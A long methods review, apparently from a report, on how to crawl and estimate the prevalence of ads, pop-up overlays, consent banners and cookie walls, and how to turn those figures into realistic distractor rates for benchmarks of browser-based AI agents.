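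HTTP Archive's crawler does not scroll or interact with the page, so it misses dialogs that open when the visitor scrolls and ads that load only when they come into view. A crawler that always scrolls to the bottom records too many ads, including some that an agent would never reach if it found its button near the top.

Google's renderer avoids scrolling by enlarging the window to the height of the whole page, which changes the apparent size of overlays. The median page in Huang and colleagues' sample is 2.79 times as high as it is wide, or about 5,360 pixels high at a width of 1,920. A banner 200 pixels high would cover less than 4% of that image. Researchers can use these screenshots to identify types of overlay, but not to estimate how much of an agent's view the overlays block.

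**Consent choice.** A crawler that doesn't respond to cookie banners records the banners but misses what loads after a response. In Clarke and Mehrnezhad's crawl, accepting cookies increased tracker activity fivefold on average. Sakib and colleagues logged the clicks of an agent built on browser-use, an open-source framework, and instructed to dismiss overlays that were in the way. Of its 273 consent-related clicks, 201 explicitly accepted cookies and one rejected them. Within ten seconds of a confirmed consent click, scripts loaded from an average of 9.2 new third-party domains, mostly advertising ones, compared with 1.0 after ordinary clicks that loaded a page.

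An agent that accepts cookies may therefore see more ads than a crawler that ignores the banner. The agent tested used a single small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and agents using other models may choose differently. Clarke and Mehrnezhad recorded each page with the banner untouched, after accepting cookies and after rejecting them, and cleared the browser in between. Benchmark developers could do the same and weight the three versions by how often their agents make each choice.

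Sites rotate some of their content, so a single visit may miss it. Jueckstock and colleagues kept only the domains that appeared in all three repeat visits, which removed noise from their comparison of browsers. The same rule would be wrong for distractors on single pages, because a dialog shown at random to one visitor in four would appear in all three visits only 1.6% of the time (0.25³). Researchers should keep such items and record how often they appeared.

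### Sites that block crawlers

Many sites try to detect and block automated browsers. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (*Detecting Bot Detection*, 2026) measured how many sites a crawl loses this way. They opened the home pages of Tranco's top 10,000 domains from a data centre in Nuremberg, using Chromium and Firefox, each with and without a visible window. All four set-ups used Playwright, a common tool for controlling browsers, with its default settings.

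They counted a soft block when the server returned status code 403 (forbidden), 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable). Their published rates use all 10,000 domains as the denominator, including the more than 2,000 per set-up that failed for technical reasons such as missing DNS addresses. The last column below instead divides soft blocks by the sum of soft blocks and loaded pages.

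| Browser | Page loaded | Soft block | Soft blocks among responding sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium, headless | 55.5% | 15.2% | 21.5% |
| Chromium, with window | 64.4% | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| Firefox, headless | 64.6% | 6.8% | 9.5% |
| Firefox, with window | 64.6% | 6.8% | 9.5% |

Headless Chromium fares worse largely because it sends the name "HeadlessChrome" with every request. Gundelach and colleagues returned to 798 sites that had refused only headless Chromium and changed the name to "Chrome". Of the 784 that responded, 590 (75%) now loaded. The other sites must use further signals. Many more sites could start blocking automated browsers, since 46% of those scanned successfully ran scripts that looked for traces of automation tools.

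At least one set-up was blocked by 1,554 sites. Of these, 919 returned a response with the signature of a known bot-detection product. Another 353 blocked only some set-ups, which also suggests bot detection. Gundelach and colleagues therefore attribute 82% of the blocking to bot detection. The remaining 282 sites blocked every set-up they responded to, perhaps because of the crawler's location or a server fault.

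Blocking depended on the company that hosts or delivers the site, and hardly at all on the site's popularity. Of the sites on Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one set-up, compared with 26% on Akamai and 5% on Google. Gundelach and colleagues argue that researchers can't correct for the missing sites by sampling, because they don't know a site's provider before the crawl. But a DNS lookup usually reveals the provider without opening the page, and Gundelach and colleagues used such lookups to map a million domains. Researchers could therefore give more weight to the Cloudflare sites that did load. This would help only if those sites show about the same distractors as the blocked ones, which nobody can check without getting past the block.

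Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 papers based on browser crawls, published at seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83% did not mention sites blocking the crawler. Only 5% gave a blocking rate. They also found that 47% did not state whether the browser had a visible window and 90% did not report the timing of requests.

Their own crawl visited only home pages, from one data centre, at one time. It also misses sites that respond normally but send a bot reduced content. Sakib and colleagues found that blocking increases on inner pages. Among sites with at least six recorded pages, Chromium under standard Playwright was refused on 0.2% of home pages but 10.4% of pages two to six. The home-page figure is low partly because sites that block at the home page rarely yield six pages.

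The control software accounted for most of this increase. With Patchright, a modified Playwright that is harder to detect, the rise shrank from 10.1 percentage points to 1.8. Simulated mouse movements and a disguised browser profile made almost no difference. Among inner pages that participants had also visited, sites refused agents on none, people on at most 0.4%, and the set-ups with standard Playwright on 3.9% to 7.2%, so an ordinary crawler loses pages that agents can reach.

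Blocking can also add false distractors. Huang and colleagues count anti-bot challenges as overlays. If the crawler's own behaviour triggers a challenge, the data contain an obstacle that an agent using a different browser might never encounter.

### How crawls differ from real visits

Even when a page loads, a crawler may record less than a person's browser would. Of the 211 sites where Annamalai and colleagues' crawler missed fingerprinting, it failed to open only 15. On another 135, it opened the home page but the scripts did not run. The researchers inspected 11 of these: five had detected the bot after loading, four were waiting for cookie consent, and the cause was unclear for two. The crawler never accepted cookies, while participants were told to, so part of the 45% gap comes from a setting that researchers can change.

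Sakib and colleagues compared their ordinary crawlers and two agents with 26 people on the same pages. The ordinary crawlers recorded 58–68% of the tracking companies in the participants' visits, and the agents recorded 82–87%. But only about half of the companies in the agents' data also appeared in the participants' data, compared with 65–70% for the ordinary crawlers. Visit length explained much of the extra trackers in the agents' data. When the researchers cut the browser-use agent's recordings to the length of the human visits, its tracker count fell from 1.71 to 0.95 times the participants' count.

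This excess is an error in a study of human browsing, but the additional content may belong in a benchmark of computer-use agents if the crawling agent behaves like the agents in use. Repeating the comparison with visible ads and overlays would be worthwhile, because tracking companies are only an indirect measure of them.

### Why ads are harder to sample than pages

Two people who open the same page at the same moment usually see the same article but may see different ads. Barford, Canadi and colleagues (2014), in *Adscape*, describe this as a function for each page w:

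f_w(t): u(t) → a(t)

The ads a user sees depend on the time and on the user's interests, age, location and past visits. To cover every case, a crawler would have to visit each page from every place, at every time of day and with every kind of user profile. With 1,000 places, ten parts of the day and 1,000 profiles, each page would take ten million visits.

Barford and colleagues fixed the location, ignored the time of day and varied only the profile. They created 340 profiles by visiting sites about particular interests, then collected ads on 180 popular English-language sites. Over two days in October 2013, they recorded 875,209 displays of 175,495 distinct ads. On half of the sites they analysed for targeting, at least 80% of the ads appeared more often for some profiles than for others. A crawl with one empty profile would therefore have given a poor picture of the ads on those sites.

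Crawling changes the profile. In one test, 60 profiles each visited 50 random sites, and 60% of them gained more than nine new interest categories in Google's ad settings. They had started with eight on average. Barford and colleagues therefore suggest limiting a profile to about five visits before resetting it. The rate of new ads also dropped sharply after about the fifth visit to the same page.

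Each visit also costs advertisers money, since they pay for every ad displayed even if no person sees it. At an assumed price of $2 per thousand displays, the 2013 crawl would have cost them about $1,750. That is modest, but it grows with every added profile and repeat.

The collection can't serve as a distractor distribution, even for 2013, because Barford and colleagues chose combinations of site and profile to get as many distinct ads as possible. Only 2% of the sites supplied 90% of the distinct ads.

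Benchmark developers can simplify the crawl by sampling ad spaces separately from the ads that fill them. A site's layout probably largely determines the number, size and position of its ad spaces, so a few visits with one profile may be enough to measure them. A smaller crawl with several profiles could then collect the images and text to fill them. Developers should check on a subset of sites that size and position stay the same across profiles, because some spaces may stay empty or change size when no suitable ad is available.

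### What to publish with a crawl

Gundelach and colleagues recommend that every crawl study report its browser, version and display mode, how often the crawl was blocked or failed, the hosting providers in its sample, and any measures taken to avoid detection. If the crawl collects distractors, readers also need to know the settings that determine what appears on a page after it loads. The table shows an example record for an invented crawl.

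| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Frame | CrUX list for October 2026; 500 random origins from each of ranks 1–1,000, 1,001–10,000 and 10,001–100,000 |
| Pages | Home page and five inner pages reached by random links, in one session per site |
| Location and network | Frankfurt and Virginia; cloud data centres |
| Browser | Chromium with its full version number, visible window of 1,280 × 720 pixels |
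| Control software and stealth | Patchright with its version number; no disguised browser profile |
| Cookies and history | Empty profile for each site, logged out |
| Waiting time | 60 seconds per page, with the time at which each item appeared |
| Scrolling | One window height every five seconds, with a screenshot at each stop |
| Consent | Three separate runs: no answer, accept, reject |
| Repeats | Three visits on different days, with all items kept |
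| Ads | One empty profile for ad spaces; 20 interest profiles for content, reset after five visits |
| Losses | DNS failures, time-outs and blocks counted separately, by page position and hosting provider |

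## Detecting ads and overlays and estimating how common they are

A crawl of a few thousand sites produces more pages than a research team can label by hand, so a program has to pick out the distractors. It can match the page's code against known patterns, examine the layout, or run an image model on a screenshot. All three methods make mistakes, which will carry over into any benchmark that takes its frequencies from the raw counts.

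### Filter lists

Ad blockers recognise ads using filter lists, which contain thousands of rules. Many blockers use EasyList, whose rules typically give either a web address that serves ads or a pattern that matches the page elements containing them. A crawler can use the same rules to record whatever matches instead of removing it.

*Targeted and Troublesome* (Moti, Senol et al., 2023) used EasyList to count ads on children's websites. The crawler searched the DOM for matching elements, skipped any less than 30 pixels wide or high, and saved the position, size and a screenshot of the rest. The researchers checked 105 of the recorded ads and found that 85% were correct, 7.5% were not ads, and 7.5% were blank. A blank space won't distract an agent that works from screenshots, but its code may still reach an agent that reads the DOM. The researchers also found no ads on 50 random pages where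 the crawler had detected none, though with so small a sample the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Filter lists depend on addresses and names that someone has already catalogued. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (2017) proposed looking instead for the marks that identify an ad to people, such as the AdChoices icon. The law requires ads to be recognisable, and there are only a few standard marks. A detector of this kind has few false positives but misses some ads. *AutoFR* (2022) reports 5 false positives among 1,040 ads that one such detector found, but 49 of the sites in its tests also served ads without a mark. Moti and colleagues gave up on matching the icon because its shape varies between ad companies and some ads hide it.

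### Position, stacking order and area

Overlays have layout features in common whatever they contain. Most keep a fixed position while the page scrolls, or have a positive z-index, the number that sets which element lies on top. Rasaii, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cookieverse*, combined these features with keywords in a tool called BannerClick, which finds consent banners in four steps:

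1. It searches the page for visible elements that contain a typical word, such as "cookies" or "consent", in any of 12 languages.
2. From each match it climbs the DOM to an element with a fixed position or a positive z-index.
3. It goes back down to the smallest element that still holds the banner's text and buttons.
4. If it finds nothing, it repeats the search inside each visible frame.

Researchers counted 518 banners by eye on Tranco's top 1,000 sites. BannerClick found 513 of them and raised 4 false alarms. It missed one banner in a shadow DOM, a separate part of the page's tree that ordinary searches skip, and another that used words not on its word list.

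Frames and shadow DOMs are a bigger problem for other kinds of overlay. Rasaii, Gosain and Gasser (2023), in *Thou Shalt Not Reject*, studied cookie walls, which are banners that make visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying. Of the 280 walls they found, 132 were in frames and 76 in shadow DOMs, so searching only the main DOM would have missed 74%. They found the walls in frames and shadow DOMs by extending BannerClick, which controls a live browser and can search inside frames from other domains. A researcher with only the main page's saved HTML can't do this afterwards, so the crawler should run the detector during the visit, or at least save each frame's size and position, which the browser reports even when the content is inaccessible.

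Position and stacking order alone would also flag menus, page headers and chat buttons, most of which block nothing. Area and overlap help filter out the harmless ones. *From UI to Code* (2026), which checks ads in mobile apps, calls an ad oversized if it fills more than 30% of the screen, and counts a separate violation if the ad's box overlaps another clickable element or an input field. The overlap rule is more useful for agents, because a small banner over the "Book" button does more harm than a large one beside it.

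A dialog needs two area measurements, the area it covers and the area it blocks from clicks. In a 1,280-by-720-pixel window, a 500-by-400 newsletter dialog covers 22% of the view, but if a dark backdrop fills the window and intercepts clicks, the agent can't use any of the page behind it. With both figures, benchmark developers can reproduce a dialog's appearance and its effect separately.

A single snapshot also misses items that appear later. *ADHERE* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) used mutation observers, browser functions that report changes to the DOM, to catch ads that load late or change size. It found 87% of pop-up ads on desktop pages and 80% on mobile pages. Consent banners are easier to catch, since more than 94% of the banners BannerClick detected turned up on its first attempt, as soon as the page had loaded.

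### Image models and WebOverlay

An image model works from the rendered page, so it can detect an overlay whether or not the overlay's code sits in a frame. For WebOverlay, the Google project whose sample the previous section described, Huang and colleagues trained a model to detect whether a full-page screenshot contains an overlay. They defined an overlay as any floating, sticky or fixed element that obstructs the main content, including consent banners, login and newsletter dialogs, and anti-bot challenges.

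Long pages are hard to classify because the model's input is a square of 896 by 896 pixels. If a page is 1,920 pixels wide and eight times as high, shrinking it to fit reduces a 30-pixel close button to less than 2 pixels. Huang and colleagues instead cut three full-width strips from the top, middle and bottom of the page, where overlays appear when Google's renderer enlarges the window. A banner fixed to the bottom of the window appears at the bottom of the screenshot, and a centred dialog appears in the middle. The model scores each strip, and the highest score determines the page's label.

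To train it, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, label 7,500 pages. They then tested several methods on 2,364 other pages. Human annotators had marked 420 of these (17.8%) as containing an overlay. In the table, precision is the share of flagged pages that contain an overlay, recall is the share of overlay pages that the method flags, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

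| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules applied to the HTML | 33.3% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Small image classifier (MobileNetV4) | 19.5% | 81.7% | 31.5% |
| Object detector | 29.4% | 60.2% | 39.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, whole page | 85.2% | 94.8% | 89.7% |
| Trained model, whole page | 94.7% | 71.7% | 81.6% |
| Trained model, three strips | 85.1% | 86.9% | 86.0% |

The poor score of the HTML rules is only weak evidence against layout methods in general. The rules searched the saved code for signs of a dialog and a dismiss button, without access to the final styles the browser applied or the boxes it drew. BannerClick had access to both and made few errors, but it looked for only one kind of overlay, and on popular sites.

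Gemini's recall fell from 99.4% on pages less than twice as tall as they were wide to 59.1% on pages at least eight times as tall as wide. On the tallest pages, which contained only 22 overlays, the trained model reached 81.8% recall when given three strips. Gemini found 21 of the 22 when given the same strips.

By the paper's price estimates, labelling a million pages costs $63 with the trained model, $381 with Gemini on whole pages, and $1,143 with Gemini on strips. Even at the highest price, labelling 10,000 pages would cost about $11, so a benchmark team has little reason to train its own detector. Taking screenshots at the agent's window size also avoids the long-page problem.

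The human labels were biased toward Gemini's verdicts, a problem other teams could easily repeat. To save time, the annotators saw Gemini's verdict already filled in and only had to confirm or correct it. Huang and colleagues then had 289 of the pages relabelled without the verdict. The two sets of labels differed on 12 pages, and on 11 of these the original label matched Gemini's verdict. On the long pages in this subset, Gemini's F1 was 88.9% against the original labels but 63.6% against the new ones, while the trained model scored 92.9% against the new ones. The pre-filled verdicts had therefore made Gemini look more accurate than it was, and ranked it above the trained model instead of below it.

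The result was similar on a separate set of 592 pages, which were labelled without using any model's output. Of the 117 long or foreign-language pages in this set, 19 had an overlay. Gemini found 4 of these overlays, and the trained model found 16. The two performed about equally well on the other 475 pages.

The 17.8% figure is not a reliable estimate of how common overlays are on the web, because the test set over-represents long pages. Overlays appeared on 8.8% of the 491 pages in the long-page group and on 20.1% of the rest. The 8.8% may be too low if annotators accepted Gemini's "no overlay" verdict on long pages where it had missed one. In the set that annotators labelled without seeing Gemini's verdicts, overlays appeared on 16.2% of pages in the long-page group and on 22.5% of all pages.

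### Correcting a count for detection errors

A detector's raw count can be far from the truth. The HTML rules flagged 840 of the 2,364 pages, or 35.5%, twice as many as had an overlay. If the detector's error rates are known, the Rogan–Gladen correction removes the bias. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The flagged pages consist of correct detections and false alarms:

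p = π · Se + (1 − π) · (1 − Sp)

Solving for π gives the correction:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

- π is the true prevalence.
- p is the share of pages that the detector flags.
- Se is its sensitivity, the share of overlay pages that it flags. This is the same quantity as recall.
- Sp is its specificity, the share of clean pages that it leaves unflagged.

The HTML rules flagged 280 of the 420 pages with an overlay, so Se = 0.667. They also flagged 560 of the 1,944 clean pages, so Sp = 1,384 / 1,944 = 0.712. With p = 0.355, and before rounding, the formula gives

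π = 0.0673 / 0.3786 = 0.178

This necessarily matches the 17.8% that the annotators found, because both error rates come from the same 2,364 pages, so the calculation only illustrates the method. In practice, a team would draw a few hundred random pages from its crawl and have annotators label them by hand without seeing a model's labels. It would then estimate Se and Sp from those pages and use them to correct the count for the whole crawl.

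The correction works much better with a good detector. An error of one percentage point in specificity (Sp) moves the estimated prevalence by about 2.2 points for the HTML rules, but by 1.0 for the three-strip model, whose specificity is 0.967. If a team labels 500 clean pages by hand, the standard error of Sp is about 2 points for the HTML rules, which alone adds an uncertainty of 4.4 points to the prevalence. For the three-strip model, both figures are 0.8 points.

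Error rates also differ between kinds of page. The three-strip model raised false alarms on 2.3% of the clean pages in the ordinary group and 6.5% of those in the enriched group. If a crawl's mix of pages differs from the labelled sample's, the team should correct the estimate for each group separately and then combine the results.

### Measuring ad density

Ad density can mean the number of ads on a page, the number on one screen, or the share of some area that ads fill. The advertising industry also uses a measure based on height. The Coalition for Better Ads, which advertisers, publishers and technology companies formed in 2016, publishes the Better Ads Standards, a list of ad formats that people find especially annoying. According to PPC Land's *Coalition for Better Ads*, the Coalition divides the total height of all ads in the main content by the height of that content, which excludes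 headers, footers and navigation. Ads beside the main content also count, and each sticky ad counts once.

A hypothetical page shows how much the measures differ. The page is 1,280 pixels wide and 5,000 high, and its main content is 4,000 high. It has four 300-by-250-pixel ads within the text and a 728-by-90 banner that stays at the bottom of the window. The first screen, 720 pixels high, shows one of the four ads and the banner.

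| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per page | 4 + 1 | 5 |
| Ads on the first screen | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Share of the page's area | 365,520 / 6,400,000 | 5.7% |
| Share of the first screen's area | 140,520 / 921,600 | 15.2% |
| Better Ads density | (4 × 250 + 90) / 4,000 | 27.3% |

For an agent that works from screenshots, the share of each screen that ads cover is the measure closest to what the agent receives. A benchmark that treated the 27.3% as a share of the screen would show nearly twice as much advertising as the first screen of this page contains.

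The Standards reject mobile pages with an ad density above 30%, and Google's *About mobile ad experiences* also measures this density by height. In January 2026 the Coalition added the first density limits for desktop pages, which are 30% if the page has a sticky video ad and 50% otherwise. These limits took effect in May 2026 at the earliest. The Standards also reject formats such as pop-up ads, countdown ads that appear before the content, and sticky ads that fill more than 30% of the screen.

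The Coalition based its limits on surveys in which people read articles with different ads and rated how annoying the ads were, so the limits don't show when agents begin to fail. They matter for a distractor distribution because Chrome enforces the Standards. If a site keeps breaking them, it has 30 days to fix the problem before Chrome removes all of its ads. Sites therefore have a strong reason to avoid the most obstructive formats, and an agent running in Chrome may see no ads on a site that missed the deadline. It isn't clear whether Chrome also enforces the 2026 limits. Consent banners are not ads, so the Standards don't limit them.

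### How common ads and intrusive formats are

Moti and colleagues ran seven crawls of 2,004 children's sites in April 2023, from five cities in Europe and the United States. They accepted all cookies and scrolled through each page. They recorded 70,303 ads on 71,567 page loads, or 0.98 per page. In their check, 85% of recorded ads were real and visible. If that share holds for all the crawls, the figure is about 0.8 per page. In an average crawl, the crawler found ads on only 36% of sites. (The paper's text describes this as a share of pages, but its table counts sites.) On desktop, the crawler recorded slightly more ads per page from New York (1.09) than from Frankfurt (0.95).

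The crawler recorded at most ten ads per page and closed pop-ups before counting, so these figures miss some ads on crowded pages and most pop-up ads. Children's sites may also carry fewer ads than news sites, or different ones. The figures are therefore more useful for estimating the shape of the distribution, in which many pages have no ads and a smaller group have several each, than for estimating the mean on the sites where agents work.

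Intrusive formats are much rarer. Yan and colleagues collected the results of Google's manual reviews every day from April to August 2019. On an average day, 690 desktop sites (1.1%) failed the Better Ads Standards and 61,025 passed. On mobile, where the rules are stricter, 1.6% failed. Failures were less common among the most popular sites. On desktop, 0.7% of reviewed sites in the top 100,000 failed, compared with 2.4% of those ranked between 200,000 and 300,000.

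Google reviewed only about 6% of the top million sites, and its testers missed some violations. Yan and colleagues ran their own tool on the top million and found violations on 4,601 desktop and 5,540 mobile sites, more than six times as many as Google's reviews found. The prevalence is these counts divided by the number of sites that loaded, which is below a million. Even so, a benchmark that shows a pop-up ad in every run is a stress test rather than a simulation of typical browsing.

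Pop-ups probably account for most violations of the rules on desktop sites. Google's *Helping publishers bust annoying ads*, written about two months after the company started reporting violations to publishers, put them at 97% of desktop violations. That figure predates Chrome's filtering, which may have changed the mix.

Older research measured ads by the work they give the browser. *adPerf* (Pourghassemi, Bonecutter and colleagues, 2020) attributed about 15% of page-loading activity on 350 leading news sites to ads. This measure of delay can't stand in for ad density, because a small ad with a heavy script may delay the page more than a large static image.

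### Consent banners

Consent banners are far more common than intrusive ads, but published figures for banners range from under 30% to 74% of sites. Three further studies help explain this range. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) replayed archived copies of European home pages. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) opened the same popular sites from ten countries. Clarke and Mehrnezhad used a crawler in Britain to visit sites at three levels of popularity.

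| Study | Sites | Location of the browser | Sites with a banner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rasaii and colleagues, early 2022 | Reachable sites in Tranco's top 10,000 | Germany | 47% |
| Same | Same | Six places outside the EU | Under 30% |
| Dimova and colleagues, September 2024 | 11,364 sites with European country domains | United States (archived pages) | 35.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | 420 of the most popular .com sites | Germany | 73.8% |
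| Same | Same | Eight countries outside the EU | 36.7–46.2% |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad, May 2026 | 2,061 reachable sites on the Tranco list | Britain | 51% |

Location has a large effect on whether the same site shows a banner. Of the 420 sites that Yu and colleagues compared, 119 showed a banner in all ten countries and 97 in none. Many of the others showed one in only two or three countries, including Germany and Spain, the two EU members in the study.

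Prevalence also varies with site popularity. Clarke and Mehrnezhad found banners on 63% of sites in the top 1,000 but on 36% of those outside the top 10,000. Their overall figure of 51% comes from sampling 1,000 sites at each popularity level, so different proportions would have changed it. Yu and colleagues used even more popular sites and opened each one by hand before including it. This manual check excluded infrastructure domains and probably contributed to their high figures.

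The 35.7% looks low for European sites, mostly because of the method. The archive had captured the pages from the United States, and some of the scripts that draw banners were missing. Dimova and colleagues manually checked 500 sites and found that their method had captured only 53.2% of the banners. An earlier study they cite used the same detection tool on live European sites and found banners on 57.2% of them.

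The correction from the previous section gives nearly the same prevalence for both datasets. The tool's precision was 100% in its developers' test, so Sp is about 1 and the formula reduces to π = p / Se. The estimate is 35.7% / 0.532 = 67% for the archived pages and 57.2% / 0.869 = 66% for the live crawl, where the tool's recall was 86.9%. The agreement is partly luck, because the site samples differ and the 53.2% recall for the archived pages comes from a small check. But both results suggest that about two thirds of popular European sites show a banner to European visitors.

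Banner rates on globally popular sites are a poor estimate of the rates on local ones. Yu and colleagues also crawled the most popular sites under each country's own domain. In Australia, Canada, India, Singapore and South Korea, an average of 14.2% of these local sites had a banner, compared with 39.7% of the global sites opened from the same countries. In South Korea, only 1.8% of the local sites had one. A benchmark for agents that shop on Korean sites from a Korean server would therefore need almost no consent banners, while one for agents that use global sites from Frankfurt would need them on about three-quarters of sites.

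A distractor distribution also specifies what the banners look like, and Clarke and Mehrnezhad's data on 1,058 banners supply several of the probabilities:

| Feature | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Position | Bottom 43.5%, middle 33.7%, corner 11.6%, top 9%; left, right and full page are rare |
| Choices | Accept, reject or settings 51%; accept or settings 22%; accept or reject 16%; information only 5%; accept only 3%; accept or pay 2% |
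| Emphasis, where there is a choice | Equal 65%, "accept" more prominent 35% |

The most common labels, "Accept all" and "Reject all", each appeared on only about a fifth of the pages with a banner. The researchers counted 147 different labels for accepting and 112 for rejecting, so a benchmark that always uses the same two labels would be easier to learn than the real web.

The row on emphasis also shows how often one common form of deceptive design appears. Clarke and Mehrnezhad's program classed a button as emphasised if, for example, it was the only filled or coloured one and the others were plain text or smaller.

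These frequencies will go out of date. The number of banners in Dimova and colleagues' archive grew throughout the six years from September 2018. In Britain, a change in the law that took effect in February 2026 exempts some analytics cookies from consent, which may reduce the number of banners there.

### Cookie walls

Cookie walls are rare overall but concentrated in Germany. Crawling from Germany, Rasaii and colleagues found them on 280 of 45,222 sites, or 0.6%. Among the sites most popular in Germany, the walls appeared on 2.9% of the top 10,000 and 8.5% of the top 1,000. More than a quarter of the sites with a wall were news and media sites. A uniform rate of 0.6% would be too low for an agent that reads German news and too high for most other agents.

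Location has a smaller effect on sites that already use a wall. In *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)*, Stenwreth, Täng and Morel (2024) visited 804 such sites with 26 combinations of browser, operating system and location. They detected the wall on an average of 780 sites when visiting from Sweden and 581 when visiting from the United States.

Some of these walls appeared only after the crawler moved the mouse or scrolled. Others looked like ordinary consent banners, and a second overlay asked for payment only if the visitor clicked "Reject". On 93 of the sites, some articles were behind a further paywall even after the visitor clicked "Accept". To reproduce sites like these, the benchmark has to let the next distractor depend on the agent's last click.

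## From pages on the web to what an agent meets during a task

A crawl measures prevalence, the share of pages or sites that contain a distractor, but a benchmark should be based on exposure, which is how often an agent meets the distractor while doing a task. The two differ because agents visit some sites far more than others, open several pages on the same site, and see only part of each page.

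In *Exposed*, Shen, Sood and Weitzel (2025) compared how common online tracking is across sites with how often people meet it. They matched about 6.3 million visits, made by 1,132 American adults in June 2022, to scans of the sites for seven kinds of tracking. The three most invasive kinds were present on nearly 9% of the domains, but the average person met each of them on only 3–6% of visits. Even so, 91.7% of people met one of the three, canvas fingerprinting, at least once during the month.

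Benchmark developers could use the same method for distractors, with a list of an agent's visits and a crawl of the sites on it. They would need to change Shen and colleagues' assumption that whatever the scan found on a site is present at every visit, because it would be wrong for a consent banner that disappears once the visitor has answered it.

### Weighting by traffic and by task

Most page loads go to a small number of sites. In *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022) analysed data from several hundred million Chrome users who had agreed to share their browsing history. On Windows, six sites received 25% of page loads, the top 100 received just under 40%, and the top 10,000 about 70%. A crawl that samples uniformly from the top million sites would draw only 0.01% of its sample from the top 100.

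Time is even more concentrated than page loads, with seven sites taking half of all time on Windows. Page loads are the better weight for distractors that appear as soon as a page opens, and time is better for those that appear later. The weights also need to match the country. Among sites in at least one country's top 1,000, more than half were outside the top 10,000 in every other country that Ruth and colleagues studied.

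But human traffic only partly indicates which sites agents visit. YouTube took the most time in 40 of the 45 countries, and few people need an agent to watch videos. The evidence on agent use is still coarse. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites one study in which programming made up 58% of the tokens (units of text) that developers processed through a model marketplace, and another in which people used Perplexity's Comet browser agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. Neither finding shows how often agents visit each kind of site.

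The mix of tasks can greatly change how often an agent meets a distractor. In a hypothetical crawl of 800 blogs and 200 shops, 20% of the blogs and 60% of the shops show a newsletter dialog, for an overall prevalence of 28%. An agent that makes 90% of its visits to shops and 10% to blogs would meet the dialog on 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56% of site visits, twice the rate in the crawl.

### The chance of meeting at least one distractor

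A task usually takes an agent through several pages. If each page shows a distractor with probability p, the chance of meeting at least one on n pages is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that none of the n pages has an overlay. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the pages are independent, so an overlay on one page doesn't change the chance of an overlay on the next. Pages on the same site clearly violate this assumption.

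The table covers a task of ten pages, with p set to 17.8%, the share of pages with an overlay in Huang and colleagues' test set. This value is illustrative and is not a reliable estimate for the web.

| Behaviour of the overlay | Chance of at least one | Mean number of pages with an overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Independent on each of ten pages | 85.9% | 1.78 |
| Once on each affected site, three sites | 44.5% | 0.53 |
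| On every page of each affected site, three sites | 44.5% | 1.78 |

The second row resembles a consent banner, and the third resembles a sticky ad. Both appear in the same share of tasks, but the ad appears on more than three times as many pages. A benchmark that matches only the share of tasks with an overlay can therefore show far too few ads or far too many banners.

The number of sites also varies between tasks. In *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for browser agents, tasks span 2 to 14 websites. With the same p and one chance per site, the probability of at least one overlay would range from 32% to 94%. If the sites differ, developers can give each its own probability and multiply the chances of not meeting an overlay on each site to get the probability of meeting none.

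The simple formula can fail badly, as data from Shen and colleagues show. On average, people met keylogging, which captures what a visitor types, on 4% of visits and session recording on 3%. If visits were independent, keylogging would have reached more people, but it reached 84.9%, compared with 89.7% for session recording. Keylogging was spread less evenly across people, with a mean of 309 encounters per person and a median of 26, compared with a mean of 155 and a median of 54 for session recording. A few sites that some people visit very often would produce this pattern.

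### What changes exposure during a task

Some distractors appear only after a delay, so whether an agent meets them depends on how long it stays on the page. The agents that Sakib and colleagues tested stayed on pages several times as long as people did. In *CAP*, however, people took an average of 16.3 minutes per task, while the agents Genspark and Dia took 1.7 and 1.1 minutes. Both agents completed little of the work, so they may have visited fewer pages. Developers therefore need to measure the time per page for each agent.

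Ads can also change while a page stays open. *How many relevant ads do we see each day?*, an Adalytics article about one person's ad log, describes a page left open in a background tab for a day. The site loaded new ads every 15 to 20 seconds, and a single advertiser accounted for 2,081 ads in that month's log. At 20 seconds per ad, each ad space would change three times while an agent spends a minute on such a page. A change between a screenshot and the next click could also shift the layout.

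Scrolling brings more ads into view and can open dialogs. Exit dialogs usually open when the pointer moves towards the top of the window, as if to close the tab. Whether an agent triggers them depends on how it controls the browser. SuperScraper, an agent that Sakib and colleagues built to work from screenshots, moves the operating system's mouse pointer. The browser-use agent in the same study sends commands directly to Chromium and can leave a page without moving a pointer.

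A saved consent choice removes most consent banners from later visits. An agent that makes 20 bookings on one hotel site sees the banner 20 times if every task starts with a fresh browser profile, but perhaps only once if the profile keeps its cookies. People's own browsers are closer to the profile that keeps its cookies. *You, the Web and Your Device* (2018) reports that home users of Chrome and Firefox on PCs visited just over 30 pages a day, on a small and fairly constant number of domains.

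After a consent click, the extra scripts load mainly when the page reloads or the agent moves to another page. Sakib and colleagues counted an average of 11 to 12 new third-party script domains in those cases, compared with 1.7 when the page stayed as it was. An agent would therefore tend to encounter the extra ads on the page that loads after the click.

Logging in changes the mix of distractors. A logged-in agent no longer sees login prompts, and a shop may stop offering its newsletter to a customer who already subscribes. The agent may instead see notices about loyalty points or unread messages.

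Ad blocking can remove nearly all ads. eyeo's *Ad-blocking report 2026* (2026) estimates that 1.1 billion people were blocking ads in late 2025, though eyeo sells ad-filtering technology and has an interest in a high figure. An agent working in one of their browsers would see few ads, while an agent in a cloud browser sees them unless its developer installs a blocker. Benchmark developers should treat these as two settings, because removing a third of the ads from every run would represent neither.

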